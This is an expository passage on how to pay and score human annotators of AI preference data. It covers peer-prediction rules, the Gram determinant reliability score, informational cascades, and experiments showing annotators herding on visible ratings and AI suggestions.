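The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer X to Z and most prefer Z to Y, the majority preferring X to Y must be larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley-Terry formula implies this, so anyone who fits an ordinary reward model already assumes it. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each person's best strategy when everyone else is honest, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers.

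They tested the rule on SUSHI, a dataset of Japanese people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women aged 30 to 49, most of whom had grown up in the same part of Japan and all of whom had spent more than five minutes on the task. For each woman, they averaged the payments from 100 random triples. More than 75% of the women had a positive average, compared with about 50% when random answers replaced all the real ones. The rule therefore rewards honest groups, but it is a poor test of individuals, because nearly a quarter of these apparently careful women would have earned nothing or lost money even though the sample was chosen for its similar tastes.

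### Paying for rankings

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, return to rewarding plain agreement, but between whole rankings. For every pair of items, a person gains a point if a peer puts the two in the same order and loses a point if the peer reverses them. If one person ranks three responses X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, Z, Y, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 1. The number of pairs in a different order is the Kendall tau distance. With M items and a distance of d, the score is

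$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2} - 2d$$

Scoring answers by plain agreement fails when people know in advance which answer is popular. The order-consistency assumption rules this out by supposing that all items look alike until people examine them, so no order is more popular beforehand. It also requires that each person's impression of two items is more likely to match the items' true order than to reverse it. Someone who thinks X is better than Y should then expect a peer to agree, even if the evidence was weak.

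Two classical models satisfy this assumption. The Mallows model treats each person's ranking as a noisy copy of one reference ranking, and the Thurstone model treats each person's ranking as based on noisy impressions of each item's quality. People can differ in how noisy they are, which is an advantage over the bonus-penalty payment, whose proof assumes that all annotators are equally reliable.

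The main theorem is that honest ranking is stochastically dominant, meaning that if peers are honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as any other to reach any given score. The proof turns a dishonest ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison and makes agreement with peers more likely, so no swap lowers the chance of reaching any score. The result therefore also applies to bonuses paid for reaching a cutoff score.

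This theorem only compares honesty with one person deviating, so it doesn't rule out a whole group agreeing to rank responses by screen position, which would give everyone the maximum score. The remedy is to show each annotator the responses in a different random order. If nobody can then coordinate on labels or positions, honest ranking gives everyone the highest score, tied only with everyone reversing their rankings. Shuffling does not hide length or other visible features, which Chen and colleagues call "cheap signals" and concede their rule cannot handle. An AI model's answer is another such signal, and one version of correlated agreement tries to correct for it.

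Chen and colleagues tested the rule on simulated groups of 25 people who each ranked 30 items. Honest rankings earned more than random ones at every point of the distribution, as the theorem predicts for data that satisfy its assumption. On the SUSHI data, the advantage did not hold at every point, but people's actual rankings still received substantially more high payments than random ones. As the researchers made more random swaps in one person's ranking, that person's average payment fell steadily.

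In simulations with many items, the payment also responded more strongly to a drop in care, relative to its random variation, than payments under the other rules tested. Long rankings like those collected for InstructGPT would therefore suit the rule. But it can score a pair only if a second person has also ordered it, and most sets of responses there were each ranked by only one contractor.

### When a peer's answer is not evidence

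All of these rules assume that another person's opinion is related to one's own. This can fail if tastes are purely private. Suppose each person is equally likely to prefer either of two responses, whatever anyone else prefers. Two careful people's answers then match half the time, whether they answer the same question or different ones, so correlated agreement gives them an average score of zero, the same as people who flip coins.

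Polarized tastes cause a different error. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer plain writing and 20% always prefer ornate writing, with the order of the responses shuffled. Everyone is careful and perfectly consistent, but they earn different scores when the company pairs them with random peers:

| Annotator | Match with a random peer | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers plain writing | 80% | +0.30 |
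| Prefers ornate writing | 20% | −0.30 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 0 |

The rule ranks the sincere minority below people who did not read the responses. Someone who prefers ornate writing could raise their score to 0.30 by choosing the plain response every time, so the payment encourages the conformity it was meant to prevent. A developer who removed low scorers would make the learned preference for plain writing too strong.

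The proofs avoid such cases by assumption. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) explains that Dasgupta and Ghosh assume every pair of people's answers are positively correlated, which excludes both private and polarized tastes. The extension by Shnayder and colleagues allows other patterns of correlation, but its basic version applies the same pattern to everyone.

The bonus-penalty payment assumes that it makes no difference which annotator judges a pair. Its designers consider this reasonable for the quality of language models' responses but not for political opinions. They give the example of phone buyers, some of whom want the newest technology while others want low prices and reliability. If a buyer who wants the newest technology is paid according to the answers of two who want low prices and reliability, that buyer may earn more by lying. The Kendall tau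 rule assumes one underlying order, which people see with different amounts of noise, so it can't represent two groups with opposite tastes.

The Bayesian truth serum works better when opinion is polarized, because it requires only that each group believes its own view is more common than the other group believes it is. Like f-variety, it fails when everybody has seen the same poll showing an even split. Both answers are then exactly as common as people predicted, so everybody receives an information score of zero, whether or not they answered honestly.

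Real preference data meets these assumptions better on some tasks than on others. When people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, they agreed 56% of the time, so an average annotator's expected score under correlated agreement would be only about 0.06. Peers' answers were better evidence on the dementia-care replies, where agreement was much higher.

A developer with enough data could avoid penalizing the minority by measuring dependence separately for each pair of people. An annotator who prefers plain writing and one who prefers ornate writing always disagree, so each one's answers perfectly predict the other's. Mutual information ignores the direction of the relationship, so theirs is one bit, the same as for two people who always agree. But estimating it takes many questions that both people have answered, and there are no such questions in datasets where only one person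 judges each comparison.

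## Scoring a whole dataset with the Gram determinant

Peer prediction scores one person at a time, but a developer choosing between two datasets needs a score for each dataset, and may be able to check the labels against something other than a second opinion. In *Data Reliability Scoring*, a paper for the 2026 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, Chen and colleagues study how to rank datasets when the true labels are hidden but something related to them can be observed. This is a different Chen from the one who worked on f-variety. Three of the paper's four authors also designed the bonus-penalty payment for comparisons.

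One of their examples is a hospital that reports diagnoses to an insurer. The insurer cannot examine the patients but can see the results of a cheap blood test. If the hospital made up its diagnoses at random, the test results would look much the same for patients it reported as ill and those it reported as healthy. The more the two groups' results differ, the more the diagnoses seem to depend on the patients.

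### What "more reliable" could mean

Each item has a true label, a reported label and an observation, such as the blood test. For preference data, the true label would be the response that the annotator would choose after careful thought. The misreport matrix gives the share of items for every combination of true and reported label, with the correct reports on the diagonal. The earlier table of an annotator's opinions and answers, with 0.40 and 0.10 in its cells, is a misreport matrix. Nobody can observe this matrix, but Chen and colleagues use it to define three orderings of datasets that describe the same items:

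- **Exact match.** A dataset without errors ranks above any dataset with errors. Two imperfect datasets are not ranked.
- **Blackwell.** A dataset ranks above any other that one could produce from it by changing labels at random, without looking at the items again. This ordering covers only datasets in which no true label is reported as some other label more often than as itself.
- **Distance.** The dataset with the smaller total error ranks higher. The simplest version counts wrong labels. Other versions treat a five-star rating reported as four stars as a smaller error than one reported as one star.

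A good score should be higher on average for the dataset that ranks higher.

### Volume as a measure of reliability

Suppose the labels are A and B, and the observation also has two possible values. The developer can count how often each combination occurs.

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Observation points to A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Observation points to B | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The determinant of this table is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, and the Gram determinant score is its square, 0.0225. If each column is drawn as an arrow, the determinant is the area of the parallelogram the two arrows span. If the labels are coin flips, all four cells are 0.25, both arrows point the same way, and the score is zero. If coin flips replace half of the labels, the cells become 0.325 and 0.175, the determinant falls to 0.075, and the score falls to 0.0056, a quarter of what it was. A commitment rate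 of η multiplies the score by η².

With more labels, the area becomes a volume. If J is the table of observations and reported labels, the score is

$$\Gamma = \det(J^{\top}J)$$

The matrix $J^{\top}J$, called a Gram matrix, compares every pair of columns, so the formula also works when the observation has more possible values than there are labels. Random labels lower the score much faster in this case. With five possible labels, replacing half of the dataset's labels with random ones cuts the score to 1/256 of its original value, because the score is multiplied by η² once for each possible label beyond the first.

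The score is useful because it separates the quality of the labels from the quality of the observation. Let P be the matrix that gives the probability of each observation for each true label, and Q the misreport matrix. If the observation depends only on the true label, then J = PQ. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

$$\det(J^{\top}J) = \underbrace{\det(P^{\top}P)}_{\text{observation}} \times \underbrace{\det(Q)^2}_{\text{labels}}$$

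Suppose two teams label the same items, half of which are truly A. The table shows their scores with a better and a worse observation.

| | Observation right 90% of the time | Observation right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Team with 87.5% correct labels | 0.0225 | 0.0056 |
| Team with 75% correct labels | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

The better team's score is 2.25 times the other team's in both columns, so the developer can rank the teams without knowing how good the observation is. But a single score means little on its own, because perfect labels and an observation that is right 80% of the time would also give 0.0225.

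The teams must label the same items, or items with the same mix of true labels. Perfect labels on items that split 90 to 10 would score only 13% as much as perfect labels on items that split evenly. When the two options in each comparison are shuffled, the split is roughly even anyway.

If the observation is another annotator's choice between the same two responses, the determinant is half the expected score under correlated agreement (0.15 against 0.30 in the example). The Gram determinant score therefore ranks datasets the same way as correlated agreement, as long as people agree more often than chance. It adds something only when there are more than two labels or a different kind of observation.

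### From paying people to grading data

The score is based on determinant mutual information, which is the absolute value of the determinant of the table of two people's answers. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) uses its square to pay people. Kong's method divides the questions that two people share into two groups, makes a table for each group that counts the combinations of answers, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. In an example with 11 yes-or-no questions, the determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. Both determinants are negative because the two people tend to disagree, but the payment is positive. An annotator who prefers ornate writing would therefore earn as much as one who prefers plain writing.

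This removes much of the difficulty of measuring dependence separately for each pair of people. With two possible answers, four shared questions are enough to make the payment correct on average, although a payment based on so few is very noisy. Kong proves that if each person uses the same strategy on every question, honest answers maximize a person's expected payment whatever the others do.

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study measures that are zero for unrelated answers and never rise when someone randomly alters their answers. They show that, for questions with two options, an unbiased estimate of any useful measure of this kind requires at least four shared questions. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only such measure that has an unbiased estimate, apart from rescaling. With six or more, there are others.

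Kong also used the payments to rank people. If at least three people give informative answers, and their errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed, differences between their expected payments are proportional to differences in how informative their answers are about the truth. Chen and colleagues replaced one of the two people with an observation of any type.

### Limits on what any score can rank

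Even if the developer knows the table J exactly, no score can always rank the truth above a consistent relabelling, such as reporting every A as B and every B as A. This limit also applies in peer prediction. The Gram determinant score gives the truth and the relabelling the same value.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no score can preserve the Blackwell ordering if the observation does not separate all the labels. The problem arises not only when two labels lead to identical observations, but also when the observations for one label look like a mixture of those for others. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, gives a table with this property. It could describe two annotators who can each choose A, B or a tie:

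| | Other chose A | Other chose B | Other chose tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| Chose B | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
| Chose tie | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

The answers are related, but the tie row is exactly halfway between the other two, so the determinant is zero. This is a plausible pattern for ties, so letting annotators declare them could make the score useless. The determinant is also zero whenever the observation has fewer possible values than there are labels. If annotators used HelpSteer2's seven-level scale and the observation was somebody else's choice of A or B, every dataset would score zero.

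Ranking datasets by how many errors they contain is harder still. Chen and colleagues construct two situations with three labels. In one, the first dataset has 80% correct labels and the second has 70%. In the other, the observation is more accurate, and the datasets have 59.2% and 59.6% correct labels. The tables of observations and reports are the same in both situations, so any score must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in one. The Gram determinant score ranks the first dataset higher, which is wrong in the second situation, though the datasets differ there by only 0.4 percentage points.

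When the observation does separate the labels, the score preserves the Blackwell ordering and, except for consistent relabellings, the exact-match ordering. With two equally common labels, the general theorem guarantees a ranking by number of errors only if one dataset has less than a quarter of the other's errors and both have fewer than one error in 256 labels. Preference data is much noisier than that, but the theorem is stricter than it needs to be in this case. If a share e of the labels is wrong, det(Q) is (1 − 2e)/4, so the score ranks datasets exactly by their number of errors as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Comparisons in shuffled order have two labels that are about equally common, so this result holds approximately for them.

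Chen and colleagues call a score experiment-agnostic if changing the observation never changes how it ranks datasets. They prove that, under mild conditions, the Gram determinant score is the only one with this property, apart from versions that rescale it or raise it to a power. A developer could then switch from one suitable observation to another without reordering the datasets. This holds for exact tables, but in small samples chance can change the order.

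### Estimating the score

The simplest estimate, the plug-in estimate, puts the observed frequencies into the formula. It approaches the true score as the dataset grows but, like f-variety, is too high for random labels in small samples. Coin-flip labels on 100 comparisons would score about 0.0006 on average, although their true score is zero. In the two-label example, labels with a commitment rate of one sixth have a true score of about 0.0006.

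Chen and colleagues also propose a stratified-matching estimate, which works like this for two labels:

1. Draw two items labelled A and two labelled B at random.
2. With equal probability, either pair the items that have the same label, or pair each A with a B.
3. If the observations match within both pairs, return a positive number for same-label pairs and a negative number for mixed pairs. Otherwise return zero.

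When the two labels are equally common, the result is 0.125, −0.125 or 0. In the example, with perfect labels and an observation that is right 80% of the time, it averages 0.0225, the true score. A single draw is very noisy, but a developer can average many of them. Unlike with the plug-in estimate, perfect labels have the highest expected score even in a small dataset, provided the true labels are reasonably balanced and most reports are correct.

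### Experiments

Chen and colleagues first simulated 4,000 items with five labels and corrupted up to half of the labels in six ways, such as replacing labels at random, moving them to a neighbouring value, merging two labels, or imitating the mixture of errors that people make. The score fell steadily with more corruption in all six cases. They also tested whether the score ranked six corruption levels correctly, which guessing would do once in 720 attempts. The score ranked them correctly more often as the number of items grew from 250 to 8,000. When 70% of the items had the same true label, the score still fell with corruption but varied more between trials.

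Chen and colleagues compared the score with mutual information and three other measures of dependence. All of them generally fell as errors increased, but the maximal correlation, which measures only the strongest link between labels and observations, hardly changed when two labels were merged. When two datasets had been corrupted in different ways, mutual information sometimes gave a higher score to the one with more errors, but the Gram determinant score did not. The Gram determinant score also kept the same ranking under a change of observation substantially more often than the alternatives, but that test used 100 million items per trial. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its superiority is hard to establish with limited data.

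The second experiment used 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection with ten classes. A neural network trained without the labels turned each image into a list of eight numbers, which served as the observation. For such data, the score uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two observations are instead of checking whether they are identical. The reported scores fell for all six kinds of corruption as the corruption rose to 40%.

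This result is hard to reconcile with the published method. The kernel was the ordinary inner product, which treats each label as a vector in eight-dimensional space. Ten vectors in eight dimensions always span zero volume, so every dataset should have scored exactly zero. Either the calculation differed from the description or the scores came from rounding errors. The code is public, so others can check.

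The third experiment used real data from three versions of US monthly employment figures, covering October 2005 to February 2023. The observation was the monthly change in income and employment taxes withheld from wages. Chen and colleagues sorted the changes in each series into four groups of equal size.

| Version of the employment figures | Score |
|---|---|
| First release | 3.5 million |
| Revision after one month | 24.9 million |
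| Final value | 33.9 million |

The scores are large because they are computed from counts rather than shares. They rise with each revision, as expected if revisions make the figures more accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that revisions substantially improve reliability.

But chance could explain these scores. They equal the squares of 1,872, 4,992 and 5,824, which fits tables of counts with 52 months in each group. If the tax figures were shuffled randomly among the months, the average score would be about 36 million, higher than all three, and about one shuffle in five would score higher than the final series. Employment and taxes could still be related, because with four labels the determinant is small if the observation fails to separate any one of them from the rest, even if it clearly separates the best months from the worst.

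Chen and colleagues also caution that statisticians may have used tax records to adjust the employment figures. If so, the label errors would be related to the observation, and J would no longer equal PQ.

### What could serve as the observation for preference data

The paper's closest application to preference data is a suggestion to use the score to detect incoherent star ratings in product reviews, and it does not test the score on preference data itself. To apply the score to comparisons of AI responses, a developer would need an observation that is related to careful preferences but not to annotators' errors. Chen and colleagues advise keeping the observation hidden until people have given their answers, so that they cannot adapt to it.

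Features of the responses, such as their length, are easy to obtain, but annotators see them while judging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency for longer answers to look more helpful as a common source of error in preference data. Suppose the observation is which response is longer, and careful people prefer the longer one 60% of the time. Their labels would score 0.0025, while those of an annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either would score 0.0625, the highest possible value. A richer description of the responses would have the same problem if it included length or anything else that annotators use as a shortcut.

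A repeat answer from the same annotator allows for unusual tastes, but it assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. An annotator who always picks the longer response breaks this assumption and would again earn the maximum score. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that unstable answers lean in one direction, errors may be related even without such a habit. Repeat answers also make teams harder to compare. Each team supplies its own observation, so the factor for the observation's quality no longer cancels. If attention lapses independently half of the time on each showing, the score falls to a sixteenth instead of a quarter.

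A second annotator's answers can stay hidden, and the same second annotator can check several teams. This requires that the two people's errors be unrelated, which fails if they share a habit or, as Zhang and colleagues warn, copy from similar AI models. It also requires the second annotator to be equally informative about all items with the same true label. Chen and colleagues point out in *Carrot and Stick* that comparisons of different pairs are not alike even before anyone answers them. *How Humans Help LLMs* avoids part of the problem by assuming only that two people's answers are independent for a given pair of responses.

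The difference matters when annotators take less care over some comparisons than others. Suppose that in half of the comparisons, 95% of careful people would choose the same response, and in the other half, the close calls, only 55% would. Each team is scored against one careful annotator.

| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| Careful on everything | 0.0105 |
| Flips a coin on the close calls | 0.0103 |
| Flips a coin on the clear comparisons | 0.000002 |

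Both careless teams answer half of the comparisons at random, but one keeps 98% of the score and the other loses almost all of it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that annotators thought about the close calls. Scoring the close calls separately would help only with a very large dataset, because careful answers to them would have a true score of about 0.000006. Even with 10,000 comparisons, the plug-in estimate for pure coin flips averages about the same.

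## Herding, when answers match because they share a source

People herd when they give the same answer because they follow one another or a shared source, such as an AI model's suggestion, instead of judging separately. Random answers, by contrast, are fairly easy to detect because they rarely match one another.

Herding and shared conviction can produce the same data. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators choose the same one of two apologies. They may each have read both and found that one kinder, or they may have clicked on the one that an AI tool highlighted. Only the herding annotators would have switched if the tool had highlighted the other apology, so an experimenter can detect herding by randomizing which apology is highlighted and checking whether the answers change with it.

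This test also counts persuasion as herding. An annotator may sincerely change her mind because a suggestion points out a flaw she had missed. For a developer who wants many separate opinions, this is still a problem, because one source has shaped them all. Hiring more attentive annotators would not solve it.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) lists four familiar reasons why people behave alike: punishment for deviating, a payoff for doing what others do, a taste for conformity, and communication. Annotators can face punishment if a client rejects unusual answers, and output agreement gives them a payoff for matching. The paper adds informational cascades as another reason, which requires neither pressure nor laziness.

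### How a cascade starts

In an informational cascade, people's choices stop depending on their own information because the choices they have seen outweigh it. Suppose people choose between A and B one after another, and one option is better. Each person has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier choices but not the impressions behind them.

1. The first person follows her impression and chooses A.
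2. The second person also chooses A if his impression favors A. If it favors B, the two impressions cancel out, and he flips a coin.
3. The third person has seen two choices of A. Even if her own impression favors B, she should estimate a 57% chance that A is better, so she chooses A.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her impression was. Her choice tells him nothing, so he is in the same position as she was and also chooses A.

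Everyone after that does the same, so a hundred people can end up choosing A because of the first two choices, one of which may have been a coin flip.

The cascade can easily be wrong. If A is better, the first two people both choose A with probability 0.595 and both choose B with probability 0.195. Otherwise they split, and the third person starts again from the beginning. In general, if each impression is right with probability p,

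$$P(\text{right cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At p = 0.7, 75% of cascades settle on the better option and a quarter on the worse one. A person judging alone would be right 70% of the time, so watching any number of predecessors adds only five percentage points. If 101 people judged separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 such votes. Cascades also start quickly. Even when impressions are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%.

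Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two neighboring restaurants, A and B, and A starts with a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people have private information that favors B, but the one whose information favors A chooses first and picks A. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the starting odds and also picks A. Everyone else follows, although the group's combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

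If the second person had followed her own information, the third would have learned from her choice and chosen B, as would everyone after. Banerjee calls this lost benefit to others the herd externality. The group can therefore be better off if the first few people cannot see anyone else's choice. Annotation software that hides other people's answers gives everyone this protection.

Letting people see one another's reasons would also help. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, if people could see earlier impressions as well as choices, contrary evidence would accumulate and eventually reverse a mistaken trend. When they see only choices, the trend continues unless new information arrives from outside. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 years of such models and concludes that cascades can block learning completely.

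These models assume that one option is better for everybody. On a subjective question, "better" would have to mean "what most careful people would prefer", and someone with a strong taste has good reason to ignore the crowd. Cascades are therefore most plausible for close calls, where people's own impressions are weak.

### How many independent answers a herd is worth

Copied answers add little information, and a standard formula from statistics shows how little. If n answers to the same item have a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. They are therefore worth as much as this number of independent answers:

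$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Correlation ρ | 10 answers are worth | 100 answers are worth | 1,000 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The value cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to detect in a small sample, halves the value of 100 answers.

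We can estimate the correlation ρ from how often annotators copy. Suppose each annotator copies the same suggestion with probability c and otherwise judges alone, and the suggestion is like one more person's opinion. Two answers are related only if both annotators copied, so ρ is c². If annotators copy half of the time, ρ is 0.25, and ten answers give about as much information as three independent ones.

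The correlation in the formula describes whether, with the responses held fixed, one annotator's departure from general opinion makes the same departure by another more likely. Ordinary agreement across a dataset also includes matches the developer wants, since two careful people reading the same responses tend to give the same answers.

### What a reward model learns from a herd

Random answers make a preference look weaker, but copied answers replace it with the source's preference, which can then look almost certain. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer response A, and half of all answers are not careful. The table shows the recorded share for A and the score gap a reward model would fit to it.

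| The other half of the answers | Recorded share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Also careful | 60% | 0.41 |
| Coin flips | 55% | 0.20 |
| Copied from a source that picks A | 80% | 1.39 |
| Copied from a source that picks B | 30% | −0.85 |

Coin flips halve the gap, whereas copying either more than triples it or reverses it. If the source picks B, a 60% majority for A becomes a minority once more than one in six answers are copied, and a 90% majority does once more than four in nine are. If everybody copies, the recorded preference is unanimous, and training pushes the reward model's two scores as far apart as the procedure allows.

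Over a whole dataset, the damage depends on whether the source has consistent tastes. If its choices are unrelated to the content of the responses, its errors point in different directions on different comparisons and, like random noise, can be averaged out with more comparisons. But if the source usually prefers longer or more formal responses, its errors all point the same way, and a larger dataset makes the reward model more confident in the wrong preference.

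The corrections for random noise can make this worse. In the example where the source picks A, a developer who assumed that 20% of the labels were flipped and applied Chowdhury and colleagues' correction would turn the recorded 80% into 100%, although only 60% of careful people prefer A. Methods that discard surprising labels would tend to keep the copied answers and remove the answers of people who honestly disagree.

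### Experiments with visible ratings

The best evidence that people follow earlier opinions comes from experiments that changed ratings on websites at random. Because the changes were unrelated to quality, they must have caused any later difference in ratings.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran such an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A comment with an artificially positive rating was 32% more likely to get a positive vote from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Artificially negative ratings attracted more negative votes but also more positive ones from readers who seemed to be correcting them, so the final ratings hardly changed.

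Taylor (2013), who helped design the experiment, concludes in the summary *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that a change of opinion was at least one important cause of the extra positive votes. The researchers observed the same users repeatedly and found little evidence that the altered ratings had attracted a different, friendlier audience. However, the proportion of positive votes changed within groups of users.

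Herding also varied by topic. It appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson asked in the MIT News article whether subjectivity might explain the difference. The list only partly supports this idea, since what people find fun is surely subjective, yet that topic showed no herding.

Glenski and Weninger (2016) found a different asymmetry in a later experiment on Reddit, reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. They randomly assigned 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later.

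| Random vote | Effect on posts | Effect on comments |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11% | No clear effect |
| Downvote | −5% | −37% |

On Reddit, negative votes therefore had a lasting negative effect on scores, and positive votes on comments had little effect. But Reddit shows highly rated items more prominently, whereas Glenski and Weninger describe the earlier site as ranking by time alone. A downvoted comment may have ended with a low score because few people saw it, even if the vote changed nobody's opinion. Scores were also extremely uneven, so a few very popular items strongly affect the averages. The Reddit results show that one early vote can affect an item's score, but they are weaker evidence about what voters thought.

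Other experiments suggest that people follow the crowd less when they know the product or take time to examine it. In *Culling the herd* (2016), researchers moved films up or down in the lists of peer ratings in a real video-on-demand market. The ratings influenced customers, but later reviews returned the films to their proper places fairly quickly. The paper's tentative explanation is that customers already knew a good deal about the films.

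Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, found that social influence had no effect on choices. They gave 1,107 people, almost all of them students, enough money to buy two of ten songs from the 1960s that most had never heard. Some saw star ratings, download counts or a recommendation. These signals made participants listen to more songs but didn't change which songs sold best. Participants spent about 17 minutes on average. Choices did change when people had to scroll through a list of the songs. Antenore and colleagues conclude that mental shortcuts, which people use when exploring is inconvenient, distort choices more than social influence does. The best-rated songs were the ones an earlier group had bought most often, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a misleading rating.

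The earlier Music Lab study let people download songs by unknown bands for free and found that visible download counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) used AI-generated images instead and reached the conclusion in its title. Annotators who judge AI responses are in a similar position because the responses are new to them, they lose nothing by choosing wrong, and they often have little time. They seldom see other people's votes, but they may see an AI model's answer.

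### Experiments with AI suggestions

In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 annotators labelled 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each quote. Five people labelled every quote under each of four conditions. One group saw no suggestions. Another saw GPT-4's labels as "suggested tags" below the quote, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. The fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form.

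The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting suggestions. People adopted the suggested labels even when told they came from AI. Highlighting the labels in advance increased unanimity the most, raising the share of labels that all five annotators chose from 8% to 38%. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a similar but somewhat weaker effect.

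This would change a researcher's conclusions about people in New York. Without suggestions, the majority found "basing decisions on data" as a motive for vaccination in only four quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found it in 19, which would make the motive seem nearly five times as common.

The suggestions also made the AI models look better. Schroeder and colleagues compared each model's labels with the majority's, using the F1 score, which is 1 if two sets of labels match perfectly. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against people who had seen its own. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. A developer who used assisted labels as a benchmark would partly be measuring how well each model agrees with its own suggestions.

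Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Annotators with suggestions failed simple comprehension questions about as often as those without, took no less time, and reported more confidence in their answers. Some of the change may have been legitimate, because a person checking 20 labels can overlook one that applies. Schroeder and colleagues didn't include deliberately wrong suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many of the adopted labels people would have rejected on reflection.

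Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, did use wrong suggestions, in a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had written all of them and planted the errors. They varied three things at random:

- **Early errors.** The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven.
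- **Bonus.** Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. This had no meaningful effect either.
- **Extra work.** Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68% instead of 66%, and this small difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

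The null results count against the idea that a good first impression makes people trust an AI system blindly, or that a small bonus makes them more critical. Beck and colleagues think participants may already have been doing their best. The bonus may instead have been too small or seemed out of reach.

The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. This fits the theory of cascades, in which people rely on others when their own information is weak. But every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes without them.

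People who had expressed more favorable views of AI in an earlier survey accepted more wrong figures. This finding is only a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company that recruits AI enthusiasts to check AI output will get more agreement with the AI and miss more of its errors. Beck and colleagues warn that when annotators have all seen the same suggestions, their agreement can overstate quality.

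### How each measure reads a herd

The measures differ in which herds they can detect. Suppose annotators label AI responses as harmful or harmless, and consider three groups:

- **Careful annotators** judge separately. On each response, 90% of them would give the more common answer, and each answer is the more common one on half of the responses. They change 5% of their answers on a second showing.
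- **The constant herd** answers "harmless" to everything.
- **The copying herd** follows an AI model that calls half of the responses harmful and gives the same answer when a response reappears.

Members of both herds randomly depart from the herd's answer 5% of the time. For the last two measures in the table, the developer compares each annotator with another member of the same group.

| Measure | Careful annotators | Constant herd | Copying herd |
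|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 82% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0 | 0.81 |
| f-variety, one response | at least 0.40 | at least 0.45 | at least 0.45 |
| Self-consistency | 95% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Correlated agreement | 0.32 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Gram determinant score | 0.026 | 0 | 0.041 |

Raw agreement and the minimum f-variety score, which can be at most 0.5, are both higher in the two herds than among the careful annotators. Chen and colleagues treat any lopsided vote as informative, and a herd's vote is lopsided. Asking for predictions doesn't help, since herd members may all correctly expect the herd's answer to win. Self-consistency is slightly lower in the herds than among the careful annotators, but only because of the assumed 5% of random departures, without which it would be 100%.

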